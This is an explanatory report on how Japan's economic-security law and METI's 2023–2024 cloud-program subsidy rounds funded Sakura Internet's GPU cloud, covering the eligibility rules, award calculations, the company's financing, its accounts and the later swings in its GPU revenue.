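# Japan's economic-security subsidies for Sakura Internet's GPU cloud

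## Why Japan treats cloud computing as a matter of economic security

In April 2024 Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) approved a subsidy of up to about 50.1 billion yen for Sakura Internet, a hosting company in Osaka, to install graphics processing units (GPUs) and rent them out for AI development. Developers train and run most AI models on these processors. Sakura's award was the largest of the five in METI's *Approval of Plans for Ensuring a Stable Supply of Cloud Programs* (2024), which together came to 72.5 billion yen. METI made the awards under the Economic Security Promotion Act, a 2022 law through which the state supports the supply of goods it considers critical. The critical good in this case was formally the "cloud program", meaning software that a provider uses to offer computing to others over a network.

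### Sakura Internet before the awards

Kunihiro Tanaka founded Sakura Internet in 1996 while studying at a technical college. In *さくらのレポート 2023* (2023), its report to investors, Tanaka says the company grew out of a home-built server that he lent to friends in his dormitory. It listed its shares in 2005. It rented out servers and rack space in data centres in Tokyo and Osaka until 2011, when it built a large data centre at Ishikari, on the northern island of Hokkaido, and moved into cloud services.

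Sakura Internet was mid-sized and barely growing. It had 755 employees in March 2023. Its revenue for the year to that month was 20.6 billion yen, against 19.5 billion four years earlier, and its net profit was 667 million yen, according to its *有価証券報告書* (2023), the annual filing for shareholders. Bridge Report's *Sakura internet Inc* (2023), an investor research note, put its market value at 24.6 billion yen on 16 May 2023, a month before METI approved a first and much smaller subsidy. The subsidy ceiling that METI set in April 2024 was about twice that market value from eleven months earlier, and more than twice the company's latest annual revenue, which was 21.8 billion yen according to Sakura Internet's *2024年3月期 決算短信〔日本基準〕（連結）* (2024). These comparisons somewhat overstate the award, because the spending runs over several years and METI covers at most half of the eligible cost, so Sakura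 had to fund at least as much itself.

The Digital Agency, which runs the government's IT policy, had already conditionally chosen Sakura's public cloud in November 2023 for the Government Cloud, the shared platform for ministries and local authorities. Sakura was the only Japanese company among the five providers, as its technology chief, Egusa (江草, 2025), noted in the talk *さくらインターネットの取り組み+機密コンピューティングとIPv6*. In 2023 it still lacked some functions that the agency required, and it had to meet all 305 technical requirements by the end of fiscal 2025. Full selection followed in March 2026 (Sakura Internet, 2026).

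### How the Economic Security Promotion Act works

The subsidies rest on the part of the Act on "specified critical products". The cabinet has to designate a product before any firm can claim support for it. Article 7, in the English text of Japanese Law Translation's *Act on the Promotion of Ensuring National Security* (2022), covers goods on which people's survival, daily life or economic activity depends and for which Japan relies too heavily on outside supply, or is likely to. The wording matters for GPUs because "products" include programs, and because the excessive reliance can concern either the product or the facilities, equipment and devices needed to produce it.

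The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the system, breaks the article down into four tests in Cabinet Office's *経済安全保障推進法に基づく重要物資の安定的な供給の確保 ... に関する制度について* (2024), an overview of the scheme. A product has to pass all of them:

1. People cannot survive without it, or it is so widespread that no economically reasonable substitute exists.
2. Supply is concentrated in a few countries or regions, or will probably become so unless Japan acts.
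3. Action from outside could plausibly cut off the supply, with grave effects.
4. Support under this particular law is necessary, which is harder to argue where another scheme already deals with the problem.

On 20 December 2022 the cabinet designated the first eleven specified critical products. They included cloud programs, along with semiconductors, storage batteries, fertiliser and antibiotics, according to the timeline in the Cabinet Secretariat's *特定重要物資に関する取組の方向性について* (2023).

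After designation, the responsible minister writes a supply policy for the product, explaining why supply is at risk and what kinds of project the state will support. METI published the policy for cloud programs on 19 January 2023 and revised it on 5 February 2024. A firm that wants support then submits a supply plan stating what it will do, how long it will take, how much it will cost and who will fund it. After consulting the prime minister and other ministries, the minister approves the plan if it fits the policy and its financing and organisation look adequate. The first plan approved under the Act was the University of Tokyo's plan for cloud programs, on 14 April 2023.

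Once its plan is approved, a firm must still apply for a grant to the New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization (NEDO), a public agency, which examines the application and pays. The sums that METI announces are therefore maximums, and a firm can receive less. The grants come from a fund of about 2.17 trillion yen that supports several critical products and runs from fiscal 2022 to fiscal 2030, according to NEDO's *安定供給確保支援基金事業* (2026). The firm must report on its plan every year. If it departs from the plan, the minister can withdraw the approval, and NEDO then takes steps to recover the grant.

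Cloud programs started as a minor item in this system. The Cabinet Office overview lists 20 billion yen for them in the supplementary budget for fiscal 2022, compared with 368.6 billion for semiconductors. A year later the cloud allocation was 116.6 billion yen, nearly six times as much, which made an award of Sakura's size possible. The number of cloud projects has stayed small. Ministers had approved 125 plans by the end of April 2025, of which 11 were for cloud programs, according to the Cabinet Office's *特定重要物資の安定供給確保の取組について* (2025). By November 2026 the total had risen to 169, but the number for cloud programs was still 11, according to Hamamoto's *What Are Specified Critical Materials* (2026), a compliance-software company's guide based on Cabinet Office figures.

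### METI's case for cloud programs

METI's argument, set out in its supply policy, *インターネットその他の高度情報通信ネットワークを通じて ... 取組方針* (2023), concerns "basic cloud" services, which supply the servers, networks and development tools on which customers build their own systems, as opposed to finished applications such as email. According to METI, companies with a business base in Japan hold about 30% of the domestic market for these services, and their share is falling. METI defines a "business base" as the main sites for developing the software or operating the service, so a foreign provider would not qualify merely by keeping servers in Tokyo. METI cites market researchers for the size of the market (777.7 billion yen in fiscal 2020, with 1.3 trillion expected in fiscal 2024) but gives no source for the 30% figure, which it repeated in the April 2024 announcement.

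METI expected Japanese providers' share to keep falling, mainly because of economies of scale. A cloud provider uses very large installations to offer every customer the same standard service, so its cost per user drops as it grows. The largest providers can then invest more, which widens their lead. Three American companies and one Chinese company already held about 70% of the world market, and everyone else was shrinking. METI also gave a reason specific to Japan, where customers long bought custom-built systems and suppliers charged for the labour that went into each one. This work was safe, but its margins were too thin to pay for developing standard services. METI judged that Japanese providers therefore did not have enough of the software that leading providers use to add or remove computing capacity automatically as a customer's needs change.

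The security argument builds on this commercial one. If the trend continues, METI expects Japanese providers to leave the market and their engineers to go abroad or to foreign employers, leaving nobody in Japan able to develop the software. Meanwhile, companies are moving their core systems to the cloud, and METI expects public administration and the control of infrastructure to follow. Customers cannot switch quickly, since cloud programs depend on one another and testing a replacement is very expensive. METI therefore sees a danger that a service run from abroad could stop, halting its customers' businesses, or that someone could gain improper access to important data in circumstances that Japan does not directly control.

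METI's evidence that Japan depends on foreign cloud providers is much stronger than its evidence that this dependence is dangerous. It documents the dependence with market figures and a plausible mechanism, but it cites no case of a foreign provider cutting off Japanese customers and does not estimate how likely this is, although the risk of outside action is one of the four tests for designation. METI describes in detail an ordinary commercial decline, which becomes a security problem only if a later disruption occurs when Japan has no providers of its own. One can accept this as a case for insurance, because an industry that has lost its engineers is hard to restart in a crisis, but it does not establish how much Japan should spend. METI also points to other governments that treat the cloud as strategic, including France, with 1.8 billion euros for a national cloud strategy, and Germany,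 with a budget of about 750 million euros for cloud infrastructure and services.

A subsidy for domestic capacity does little by itself about data held on foreign clouds, and policy on that data has moved more slowly. In April 2026 Kimi Onoda, the minister for economic security, told parliament that the government was still studying measures for data centres and cloud providers that handle large amounts of data. Her answer appears in the Cabinet Secretariat's *経済安全保障推進法等改正法案の審議について* (2026), a summary of the debates on an amendment to the Act.

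METI's stated goal is for companies with a business base in Japan to be able to provide basic cloud services on a lasting basis by fiscal 2027. It set no market-share or other numerical target, so it will be hard to tell whether Japan has met the goal.

### How a software category came to pay for hardware

The supply policy covers two kinds of project. The first is developing cloud software, such as the automatic scaling that Japanese providers lacked, for up to three years. The second is installing advanced computers (supercomputers, AI computers and quantum computers) whose capacity firms will rent to others for at least three years. Sakura has had plans of both kinds approved. Egusa put planned spending at about 1.8 billion yen for cloud software and about 113.5 billion yen for the GPU cloud.

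Hardware fits under a software heading because METI treats the computers as the "production base" for future cloud programs, following Article 7's wording on equipment necessary for production. METI reasons that future cloud services will have to run on advanced computers, and that the software for managing such machines efficiently is still immature. Nobody can yet specify how to write that software, so developers must learn by trial and error on the machines, which few firms had access to. Subsidising computers that start-ups and others could rent would let more people do this work.

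METI narrowed this general reasoning to AI in December 2023, when it asked companies about their investment plans ahead of the next round. The notice for that survey, *AI基盤モデルの開発環境整備に係る事前調査について* (2023), classed AI foundation models (large models, such as those behind chatbots, that developers adapt to many uses) as basic cloud programs and described AI computers as their production base. The ministry argued that generative AI would affect industry, defence, medicine and education so strongly that any constraint on its supply would do Japan grave harm, and that Japan should therefore secure the computing power at home. According to METI's published answers to applicants' questions, the ministry accepted only plans for AI computers when it took preliminary applications from 5 to 26 February 2024. That round led to the awards of April 2024.

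Classifying an AI foundation model as a "basic cloud program" is a stretch. In its supply policy, METI defines basic cloud programs as software that provides functions common to many applications and that controls hardware and data centres. A foundation model arguably meets the first half, since many applications can run on top of one, but it does not control a data centre. METI did not justify the classification in the notice and just wrote "basic cloud program" in brackets after "AI foundation model". The case for AI computing can be made without the label, but the label connected it to an existing law and fund.

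Such projects can provide only limited independence. The subsidies put machines in Japan under the management of Japan-based firms, but the American company Nvidia designs the GPUs that Sakura rents out, such as the H100. METI did not aim to exclude foreign technology, and the supply policy explicitly allows partnerships with leading foreign companies. A foreign government or supplier would find it harder to interrupt a cluster already running in Hokkaido than a service run from overseas, but Japan would still have to get the next generation of chips from abroad.

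Training an AI model consists largely of multiplying very large tables of numbers. GPUs suit this work because they have thousands of simple units that carry out the same operation on many numbers at once, whereas an ordinary processor has a smaller number of powerful cores that work through varied instructions. For big models, engineers link hundreds or thousands of GPUs through a fast network into a cluster that works on a single job.

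METI measures the size of such clusters in exaflops (EFLOPS). One EFLOPS is a billion billion (10<sup>18</sup>) additions or multiplications per second of numbers with a fractional part. The ministry counts theoretical peak speed, which real jobs do not reach, at half precision, where each number takes up 16 bits of memory. Chips work faster with shorter numbers, and AI models tolerate the rounding this involves. The ministry excludes gains from sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips multiplications by zero and which can double the speed a manufacturer advertises. On this basis, a cluster of one EFLOPS needs slightly more than a thousand H100s.

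## How METI decides who qualifies and how much they get

METI ran the 2024 round in just over nineteen weeks, starting with the survey of companies' investment plans, which was open from 26 December 2023 to 17 January 2024. METI used the survey to circulate draft criteria and wanted the answers before it set a ceiling on the subsidies. Taking part was voluntary, and METI told companies that their answers would not decide who won approval or how much they received.

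On 5 February METI introduced its revised supply policy and opened applications, which closed on 26 February. Firms had to consult officials before submitting and finish any corrections by the deadline, according to METI's *Q&A（クラウドプログラム）* (2024) for applicants. Three weeks was a short time for the detail METI's application form required. Firms had to give the type and number of GPUs that would enter service in each half-year up to March 2028, as well as the data centre's location, server layout and cooling, suppliers and funding.

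It is unclear how much outsiders influenced the review. In December, METI planned to submit the applications to a third-party committee in March. Its supply policy commits it only to consulting experts where necessary, but its notes for applicants gave independent experts a role in setting award amounts. METI named no experts in any of these documents.

METI approved the first applicants, Sakura and the internet company GMO Internet Group, on 15 April, seven weeks after the window closed, and the other successful applicants on 19 April and 10 May. In 2023, it had approved cloud plans one at a time, on four dates between April and November, according to its list of approvals. Sakura's first GPU award, in June 2023, came out of a "second round of calls", according to Global Trade Alert's *Japan* (2023), an entry in a database of trade measures. Applicants in the 2024 round therefore competed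 more directly for a single budget than before.

When METI revised its policy in February 2024, it kept the previous version for plans it had already approved or was still reviewing on 5 February, and for any later changes to those plans. Sakura's two GPU plans, from June 2023 and April 2024, therefore fall under different versions.

### Entry conditions

METI set a minimum computing capacity, which was a tenth as high for firms that started early. A firm starting its service by the end of September 2025 (the first half of Japan's fiscal 2025) needed at least 0.75 EFLOPS in total. For capacity due after that, up to the end of fiscal 2027 in March 2028, the minimum was 7.5 EFLOPS. In both cases, the firm had to maintain that capacity throughout the plan.

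The lower figure corresponds to roughly 760 H100s. That was a demanding minimum for Japan at the time, since the country's largest AI computer, at the public research institute AIST, had about 0.8 EFLOPS, according to METI.

A plan had to meet several other conditions:

- The cloud service would have at least 100 users at some point during the plan.
- The main site for managing the service would be in Japan.
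- The price would be below the market price for using comparable computers.
- The firm would operate the computers for at least three years after installing them.
- The service would be likely to help people develop general-purpose cloud software, such as programs that control this type of computer efficiently.

Some of these conditions are looser than they look. The 100 users only had to appear in the business plan. For the price condition, the applicant itself supplied the reference prices, and METI checked them against information it already held. The ministry set no minimum discount, so a firm could in principle qualify by charging slightly less than its rivals.

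METI also asked for adequate staff and funding, a business continuity plan and the prospect of continued investment. If the supply of cloud programs breaks down, which is the emergency the law exists for, the firm should "endeavour" to expand its capacity, taking account of its business environment and finances. This condition is weak for a security measure, since METI could hardly hold a firm in financial trouble to it.

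Firms that worked with foreign companies or received support from them could apply if they had a business base in Japan. But they had to confirm that the laws of the countries where they and their suppliers were headquartered would not endanger stable supply, for example by exposing technical information. METI asked only about laws in force at the time, so the confirmation does not cover later export restrictions, which limits its value for a firm buying American GPUs.

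### How METI compared the plans

Plans that met the conditions then competed under seven headings:

1. **Speed and scale.** How soon the computers would enter service, how many there would be, and how concrete the arrangements for data centres and servers were.
2. **Suitability.** Whether the processors, memory, storage and network suited the development of Japanese foundation models.
3. **Customers.** How far the firm would supply developers outside its own group, and how definite its plans for finding them were.
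4. **Price.** Whether start-ups could afford to develop on the machines.
5. **Finances and organisation.** Whether the firm had credible funding, budgets and staff.
6. **Experience.** What the firm had done in AI computing and what users thought of it.
7. **Future investment.** Whether the firm would keep investing after the plan ended.

METI did not give weights for the seven headings in its notes, but it explained in the application form how it would measure supply to outsiders. It multiplied the computing capacity offered outside the group by how long the firm would offer it, and favoured plans with a larger total. In the form's sample entry, a firm with one EFLOPS rents out half and uses the other half to train its own language model, from October 2024 to October 2026. The rented half would score 0.5 EFLOPS times two years, or one EFLOPS-year, and the other half would score nothing. A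 firm could therefore use subsidised machines for its own AI work, but it would score lower on this measure.

The definition of a group affects this score. METI treated only companies linked to the applicant by 100% ownership as part of its group, so a subsidiary in which another investor held even a small stake would count as an outside customer.

These comparisons affected the size of an award as well as whether METI approved it. METI warned applicants that, because the budget was limited, it would set each plan's maximum eligible cost partly by how well the plan matched the criteria. The six maximum subsidies that METI charged to the 116.6 billion yen budget total 114.6 billion yen, or about 98% of it.

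### Rates, the cap and future chips

The basic calculation is short:

**maximum subsidy = subsidy rate × eligible cost**

The subsidy rate is up to one half for universities, public research bodies, and companies with 2,000 or fewer regular employees. For large companies it is normally up to one third. METI also applies the lower rate to small companies that it deems large, as a rule because a large company controls them. It counts only the applicant's own employees, not those of its subsidiaries, so the parent company of a big group can count as small. Sakura had 755 employees, far below the limit.

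Eligible costs include GPUs and other equipment, whether bought or rented, as well as construction, maintenance, the wages of people working directly on the project, outsourced work, and the project's electricity and communications. NEDO's grant rules, which apply to several critical products, exclude wages for investments in semiconductor or battery plants but allow them for cloud computing.

In the 2024 round, METI capped eligible cost at 7.7 billion yen per EFLOPS. This limited the subsidy to 3.85 billion yen per EFLOPS at the one-half rate and about 2.57 billion at the one-third rate. For a cluster of H100s, the cap was about 7.6 million yen per GPU, which had to cover that GPU's share of the servers, network, building and staff. Firms could spend more but had to pay the excess themselves. Projects to develop cloud software had no such cap, but their subsidy rate was at most one third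 for every applicant.

A cap based on computing power favours chips that deliver more of it for the money, but it created a difficulty for plans running to 2028. Firms expected to buy GPUs that manufacturers had not yet announced, whose speed nobody could look up in a catalogue. METI dealt with this by assigning each future chip a multiple of the speed of a current one:

| Expected announcement | Assumed speed relative to a current chip |
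|---|---|
| Between the application and the end of 2024 | 150% |
| 2025 | 200% |
| 2026 | 250% |
| 2027 | 300% |

The applicant chose the current chip and had to justify the choice. For instance, a firm planning to buy cheap chips could not reasonably use a top model as its base. A chip counted as announced only after a formal launch with specifications, so an entry on a manufacturer's roadmap did not qualify.

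The multipliers had a large effect on the cap. About a thousand H100s count as one EFLOPS and allow 7.7 billion yen of eligible cost. The same number of chips due for announcement in 2026, with the H100 as the base, would count as 2.5 EFLOPS and allow 19.25 billion yen. METI in effect assumed that chips would improve on a fixed timetable. It did not explain in the notes how it chose the percentages, or say whether it would recalculate the cap if a chip was slower or faster than assumed.

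### Two awards worked through

METI has not published its calculations, but the formula can be applied to the available figures for Sakura and GMO. Sakura's figures come from Sakura Internet's notice to investors, *GPUクラウドサービス第２次投資計画の経済産業省によるクラウドプログラム供給確保計画の認定に関するお知らせ* (2024), and GMO's spending comes from GMO Internet Group's *Update to Notice Regarding Acquisition of Fixed Assets (GPU Servers)* (2024). That update does not include GMO's capacity or subsidy rate, so the GMO column assumes the minimum capacity needed to qualify, 0.75 EFLOPS, and a rate of one third.

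| Billion yen, except the first and fifth rows | Sakura | GMO |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 16.9 EFLOPS | 0.75 EFLOPS (assumed) |
| Cap on eligible cost (capacity × 7.7) | 130.1 | 5.775 |
| Planned spending | about 100 | 10 (GPU servers) |
| Lower of the cap and the spending | about 100 | 5.775 |
| Rate | 1/2 | 1/3 (assumed) |
| Calculated subsidy | about 50 | 1.925 |
| Maximum subsidy set by METI | about 50.1 | about 1.93 |

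The cap would have allowed Sakura up to 65.1 billion yen. Its planned spending, about 5.9 billion yen per EFLOPS, was well below the cap, so the limit of half that spending applied instead. Sakura told investors it expected a subsidy of half the investment. METI's figure matches this, which suggests that the ministry accepted almost all of the planned spending as eligible.

The total METI used for the cap may differ from the 16.9 EFLOPS Sakura published. Sakura planned to buy about 8,000 GPUs, including Nvidia's B200, which Nvidia announced in March 2024, after the application window had closed. If Sakura's February plan included the B200, METI's rules would have counted it at 150% of a current chip. This probably did not affect the award. At the one-half rate, a subsidy of 50.1 billion yen requires only about 13 EFLOPS, so METI could have counted over a fifth less capacity without the cap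 reducing Sakura's subsidy.

The cap appears to have limited GMO's subsidy. The company planned to spend 10 billion yen on servers, but its subsidy is almost exactly one third of the eligible cost allowed for 0.75 EFLOPS. On these figures, METI would pay about 19% of GMO's server bill, compared with half of Sakura's spending.

The one-third rate for GMO is an inference. METI counts only the applicant's own employees, so it might have treated GMO Internet Group as a smaller firm and paid one half. At that rate, a subsidy of 1.93 billion yen implies an eligible cost of 3.86 billion yen, which is the cap for 0.5 EFLOPS. Because 0.5 EFLOPS is below the entry minimum, METI would have had to hold GMO's eligible cost to about two thirds of the cap. Its budget rule allowed this, but a one-third rate is the simpler explanation.

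The cap seems to have been new in 2024, since METI was still preparing to set one when it ran the December survey. It would not have reduced Sakura's 2023 award. Sakura planned 2.0 EFLOPS at a cost of about 13 billion yen, and METI set a maximum subsidy of 6.8 billion yen, according to Global Trade Alert. The 2024 cap would have allowed 7.7 billion yen.

### From approval to payment

When an approved firm applies for its grant, NEDO can still change the terms or refuse. Only orders placed and contracts signed on or after the approval date count towards the subsidy. A firm that wanted to buy equipment between METI's approval and NEDO's decision had to say so in its original application.

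NEDO normally pays after the firm has spent the money and NEDO has checked the accounts, though it can pay estimated amounts earlier when it sees a need. For a project lasting several years, it sets a limit for each year and counts the lower of that limit and the subsidy rate times the year's actual eligible spending, net of other income. The subsidy therefore falls if GPUs cost less than planned, but the firm bears any extra cost unless METI agrees to increase its support. If the state changes its budget or policy, a firm with a multi-year grant has to follow NEDO's instructions on revising the grant.

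Recipients need a lot of cash up front, and they cannot freely use the equipment to raise it. For a period that NEDO sets, they need its consent to sell, scrap or pledge as collateral any machine that cost 500,000 yen or more. This matters for a company of Sakura's size, which in April 2024 was considering bank loans, a share issue and other options to pay for its plan.

Firms must report to METI each year, within three months of the end of their business year. They also report to NEDO on their spending and, once the subsidised investment is complete, on whether they are still using the equipment as planned. They must keep separate accounts for the project and normally buy through open tender.

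A firm needs METI's consent before changing its plan to seek more support, start service later, reduce capacity, lower performance or switch to a different type of product. It only has to notify METI afterwards if it changes the length of the plan by six months or less, or if costs rise by under 10% and it asks for no more money. The rule on later starts is relevant to Sakura's delivery delays.

If a firm misuses the grant, breaks its conditions or files false reports, NEDO can cancel the grant and reclaim the money. If METI has withdrawn its approval of the plan, METI decides how much NEDO recovers. In all these cases the firm also owes a surcharge of 10.95% a year from the day it received the money. On the full 50.1 billion yen, that would be about 5.5 billion yen a year, more than eight times Sakura's net profit for the year to March 2023.

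METI makes little of this information public. It told applicants it would publish each successful firm's name, the amount and an outline of the project, but not trade secrets or detailed plans. In the April 2024 announcement, METI described GMO's project only as the "provision of a GPU cloud service" and wrote "same as above" for the other four. It did not disclose the capacity it had counted, the eligible cost, the subsidy rate, the scores or the unsuccessful applicants. Sakura's capacity and spending are known because Sakura disclosed them to investors. The announcement also left out the prices firms had promised and the share of capacity they had reserved for outside developers, so anyone without access to the plans would struggle to check whether the firms are keeping to either.

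## What Sakura Internet was awarded and what it built

METI approved three plans from Sakura between June 2023 and April 2024. The first and last were for GPUs, and a much smaller one in February 2024 was for cloud software. The 50.1 billion yen ceiling applies only to the April 2024 plan.

| | 16 June 2023 | 20 February 2024 | 15 April 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | GPU cloud | Cloud software | GPU cloud |
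| Planned spending (billion yen) | about 13 | about 1.8 | about 100 |
| Maximum subsidy (billion yen) | 6.8 | about 0.6 (inferred) | about 50.1 |
| GPUs | 2,000 H100s | – | about 8,000, including B200s |
| Computing capacity | 2.0 EFLOPS | – | 16.9 EFLOPS |
| Spending per GPU (million yen) | 6.5 | – | 12.5 |
| Maximum subsidy per GPU (million yen) | 3.4 | – | 6.3 |
| Spending per EFLOPS (billion yen) | 6.5 | – | 5.9 |
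| Maximum subsidy per EFLOPS (billion yen) | 3.4 | – | 3.0 |

Spending per GPU nearly doubled between the two GPU plans, but spending per EFLOPS fell by about 9%. Sakura built the second plan around the B200, a newer and faster Nvidia chip. The plan's 8,000 GPUs average about 2.1 petaflops each (1 EFLOPS is 1,000 petaflops), roughly twice the speed of an H100.

Sakura Internet described the February 2024 plan as technical development for Sakura Cloud, its general-purpose public cloud. METI's list of approvals gives no amounts, but the ceiling for this plan was probably about 0.6 billion yen. That is one third, the maximum rate for software, of the 1.8 billion yen that Egusa gave for the software plan. It also matches a figure in Sakura Internet's *2026年3月期期末 決算説明資料* (2026), its slides on the year to March 2026, where the company put its maximum support at 57.5 billion yen, 0.6 billion more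 than the two GPU ceilings combined. However, Sakura presented the whole 57.5 billion as support for GPUs. A year earlier, in *SAKURA no REPORT 2025* (2025), the company expected 56.5 billion yen, half of its planned 113 billion yen of GPU spending.

### From the first H100s to the B200

Sakura Internet carried out its first plan faster than it had intended. In June 2023 it committed 3.2 billion yen to equipment for a launch in January 2024. Two months later, with enquiries far above its forecast, it brought forward another 7.85 billion yen of purchases. It had installed all 2,000 H100s by June 2024, nine months before the end of the plan, and they were all earning revenue by August, according to Sakura Internet's *2025年3月期第２四半期 決算説明資料* (2024).

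On 19 April 2024 Sakura Internet's board approved 21.4 billion yen for the second plan's GPU servers, water-cooled racks and network equipment, with no delivery date. In September, while preparing for the B200s, the company decided to buy 800 more H100s for 6.8 billion yen because orders from AI developers were strong. By late October it expected the B200s to arrive later than planned, so it ordered 1,072 H200s for 8.43 billion yen and 40 H100s for 0.26 billion, while keeping its B200 order. The H200 has the same peak computing speed as the H100 but more memory.

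Sakura housed the H200s in a new data centre made of prefabricated containers on its Ishikari site. Construction took about a year and a half, less than half the time needed for the site's previous building (Sakura Internet, 2025). The containers hold 40 racks and have a power supply of about 3.5 megavolt-amperes. Cold water cools the hottest parts of each server, so a rack can hold up to five GPU servers, compared with two in Sakura's older layout. Service began on 11 June 2025, about four months after the earliest date Sakura had given, though it had warned that winter weather might slow construction. If the H200s arrived in December 2024 as scheduled, they generated no revenue for about half a year.

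The B200s entered service in August 2025 and February 2026, 16 and 22 months after the board approved the purchase. Sakura's record of its spending up to March 2026 looks like this:

| Start of service | GPUs | GPUs and related equipment (billion yen) |
|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 2,000 H100s | 11.5 |
| December 2024–April 2025 | 840 H100s | 5.2 |
| June 2025 | 1,072 H200s | 7.9 |
| August 2025 | about 400 B200s | 5.3 |
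| February 2026 | about 1,100 B200s | 13.5 |

Sakura had spent 52.1 billion yen, or 46% of the planned 113 billion, including 7.8 billion on the two phases of the container data centre.

### How far the plan has got

Sakura had installed about 5,400 GPUs by March 2026, slightly over half of the planned 10,000. It has made less progress on computing capacity, because most of these GPUs are H100s and H200s. The total is roughly 7 EFLOPS, counting each H100 or H200 at about one petaflop and each B200 at the second plan's average of 2.1 petaflops. That is under two fifths of the 18.9 EFLOPS Sakura promised.

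To complete the second plan on time, Sakura would need to add about 4,600 GPUs by December 2027. In April 2026 it had not placed a firm order for any of them and planned to watch the market first. On 28 July the board approved about 26 billion yen for systems using Rubin, the Nvidia generation after the B200, and for network and other equipment, according to 界面's *樱花互联网拟投资260亿日元建设生成式AI基础设施，引入英伟达新一代GPU设备* (2026), a Chinese news report. This would bring total spending to about 78 billion yen.

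The Rubin purchase is probably part of the subsidised plan, because in April Sakura listed next-generation GPUs among the remaining items of its 113 billion yen programme. If so, the state could pay up to about 13 billion yen of the purchase price. Sakura did not confirm this in its results slides, *2027年3月期第1四半期 決算説明資料* (2026), published on the day of the decision.

Those slides also suggest that the December 2027 date has become less firm, because Sakura plans to add next-generation GPUs "according to demand" between April 2027 and March 2031. Sakura would need METI's consent to start later or reduce the capacity, but it is unclear whether METI has approved any changes. METI's list of approvals, which runs to April 2025, has one entry for each of Sakura's three plans and records no amendments. Sakura did not mention METI's consent when it bought H100s and H200s before the B200s, and it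 may not have needed any, because it had described the plan as covering the B200 "and other" GPUs.

### How Sakura paid its half

Because NEDO pays in arrears, Sakura initially had to fund more than its own half of the cost, using a share issue, bank loans and leases.

A week after announcing the second plan, Sakura Internet registered to issue up to 20 billion yen of new shares to pay for GPU servers and the expansion at Ishikari. It made the offering in the year to March 2025. The company reports that it issued 4.27 million shares that year, adding 11% to the total, and that its share capital rose from 2.26 to 11.28 billion yen. Japanese companies usually book half of what they raise as share capital, so the issue brought in about 18 billion yen. Sakura's net assets also rose by about that much, after subtracting profit.

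The offering was feasible only because the share price had risen so much. The shares never traded above 718 yen in the year to March 2023, but they reached 10,980 yen the following year. At 718 yen, Sakura would have had to issue about 25 million shares to raise the same amount, equal to two thirds of its outstanding shares.

Sakura borrowed much of the rest. It planned to pay for the 800 H100s with loans, and in August 2025 it borrowed 13 billion yen from Japan's three largest banks for the B200s, repayable by December 2028, according to FilingReader's *Sakura Internet secures 13bn yen for AI infrastructure* (2025). The bank loans are unsecured, so Sakura did not have to pledge its subsidised machines as collateral.

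This spending has nearly tripled the company's total assets, from 30 billion yen in March 2024 to 88 billion in June 2026. By then it owed 57 billion. Equity still made up 35% of its assets, more than before the second plan, because the company had issued new shares.

### How the subsidy appears in the accounts

Most of the subsidy is hard to see in Sakura's results. The company states its investment figures "before reduction entries", which refers to a Japanese method of accounting for grants. If a firm buys a machine for 100 yen and receives a grant of 50 yen, it can record the machine at 50 yen and depreciate only that amount over the machine's life. The grant then lowers the firm's costs a little every year instead of appearing as a large one-off gain, so the operating profit of Sakura's GPU business already includes part of the benefit.

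Sakura booked a smaller part of the cloud-program subsidies as income below operating profit, with 160 million yen in the year to March 2025 and 617 million the year after. These sums may relate to running costs, such as wages and electricity, which create no asset whose cost the subsidy could reduce. In the second year, Sakura's ordinary profit (its profit before one-off items and tax) was 105 million yen. Without the 617 million, it would have been a loss of about 510 million.

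Sakura has therefore received at least 777 million yen, and probably far more. Half of the 52.1 billion yen spent by March 2026 would be about 26 billion yen, but it is not clear from Sakura's results how much of that NEDO has accepted and paid.

### A lost contract and idle GPUs

Revenue from the GPU business rose from 0.3 billion yen in the year to March 2024 to 6.8 billion yen in the year to March 2025. The whole company's operating profit rose from 0.9 billion yen to a record 4.1 billion yen over the same period, but a large contract then ended.

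| Quarter | GPU revenue (billion yen) | Company operating profit (billion yen) |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | 1.74 | 1.06 |
| October–December 2024 | 1.83 | 1.29 |
| January–March 2025 | 2.70 | 1.56 |
| April–June 2025 | 1.36 | −0.46 |
| July–September 2025 | 1.46 | −0.46 |
| October–December 2025 | 1.82 | −0.20 |
| January–March 2026 | 3.51 | 0.71 |
| April–June 2026 | 4.72 | 1.23 |

GPU revenue halved between the first and second quarters of 2025, just as Sakura Internet was adding H200s and hiring staff. The company had forecast sales of 40.4 billion yen for the year to March 2026 but cut the forecast twice. TipRanks' *SAKURA Internet Revises Earnings Forecast Amid GPU Sales Decline* linked the shortfall to the completion of a large generative AI project. By November 2025 the company expected sales of 36.5 billion yen and an operating profit of 350 million yen, according to Bridge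 Report (2025). Sales for the year came to a record 35.3 billion yen, but Sakura made an operating loss of 403 million yen.

Sakura Internet's *第27期中間報告書* (2025), its half-year report to shareholders, attributes the loss to strategic investment made ahead of revenue and says that the company's underlying earning power had not declined. As evidence, it cites GPU revenue 25.9% higher than in the same half of 2024. That comparison starts from a low base, because Sakura was still bringing its first 2,000 GPUs into use in mid-2024. GPU revenue in the 2025 half was 38% lower than in the six months before it.

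Sakura's results slides do not give a utilisation rate, but revenue per installed GPU can be used as a substitute. It fell from about 0.87 million yen in July–September 2024 to about 0.42 million in October–December 2025, while the number of installed GPUs more than doubled. The measure is imprecise because Sakura counts some GPU services under other headings, and it cannot distinguish idle machines from lower prices. Both contributed to the fall. Sakura reported that competition was still pushing prices down, and its president, Tanaka, later acknowledged that he had posted publicly about surplus GPUs.

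### The recovery and who is behind it

In October 2025 Tanaka told investors that the B200 was hard to sell because few customers needed such performance immediately. Four months later a large Japanese company contracted to use about 1,100 of them, the entire batch that Sakura had just installed, until March 2028. The contract started Sakura's recovery, according to *〈1年で需給一変の深層〉"GPU余剰で赤字転落"から一転･･･｢さくらインターネット急回復｣が映す国産クラウドの現在地* (茶山, 2026), a report in the business magazine Toyo Keizai. A person connected with Sakura called it a narrow escape in the report.

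According to Japan IR's *Notice Regarding Receipt of Large Order for Generative AI* (2026), a national institution ordered about 3.8 billion yen of computing in April 2026 on Sakura ONE, a ready-made cluster service using H100 and H200 GPUs, for delivery by March 2027. In May, Sakura won about 2.5 billion yen of work for the National Institute of Informatics, also running to March 2027. Tanaka said every GPU was in use by late July.

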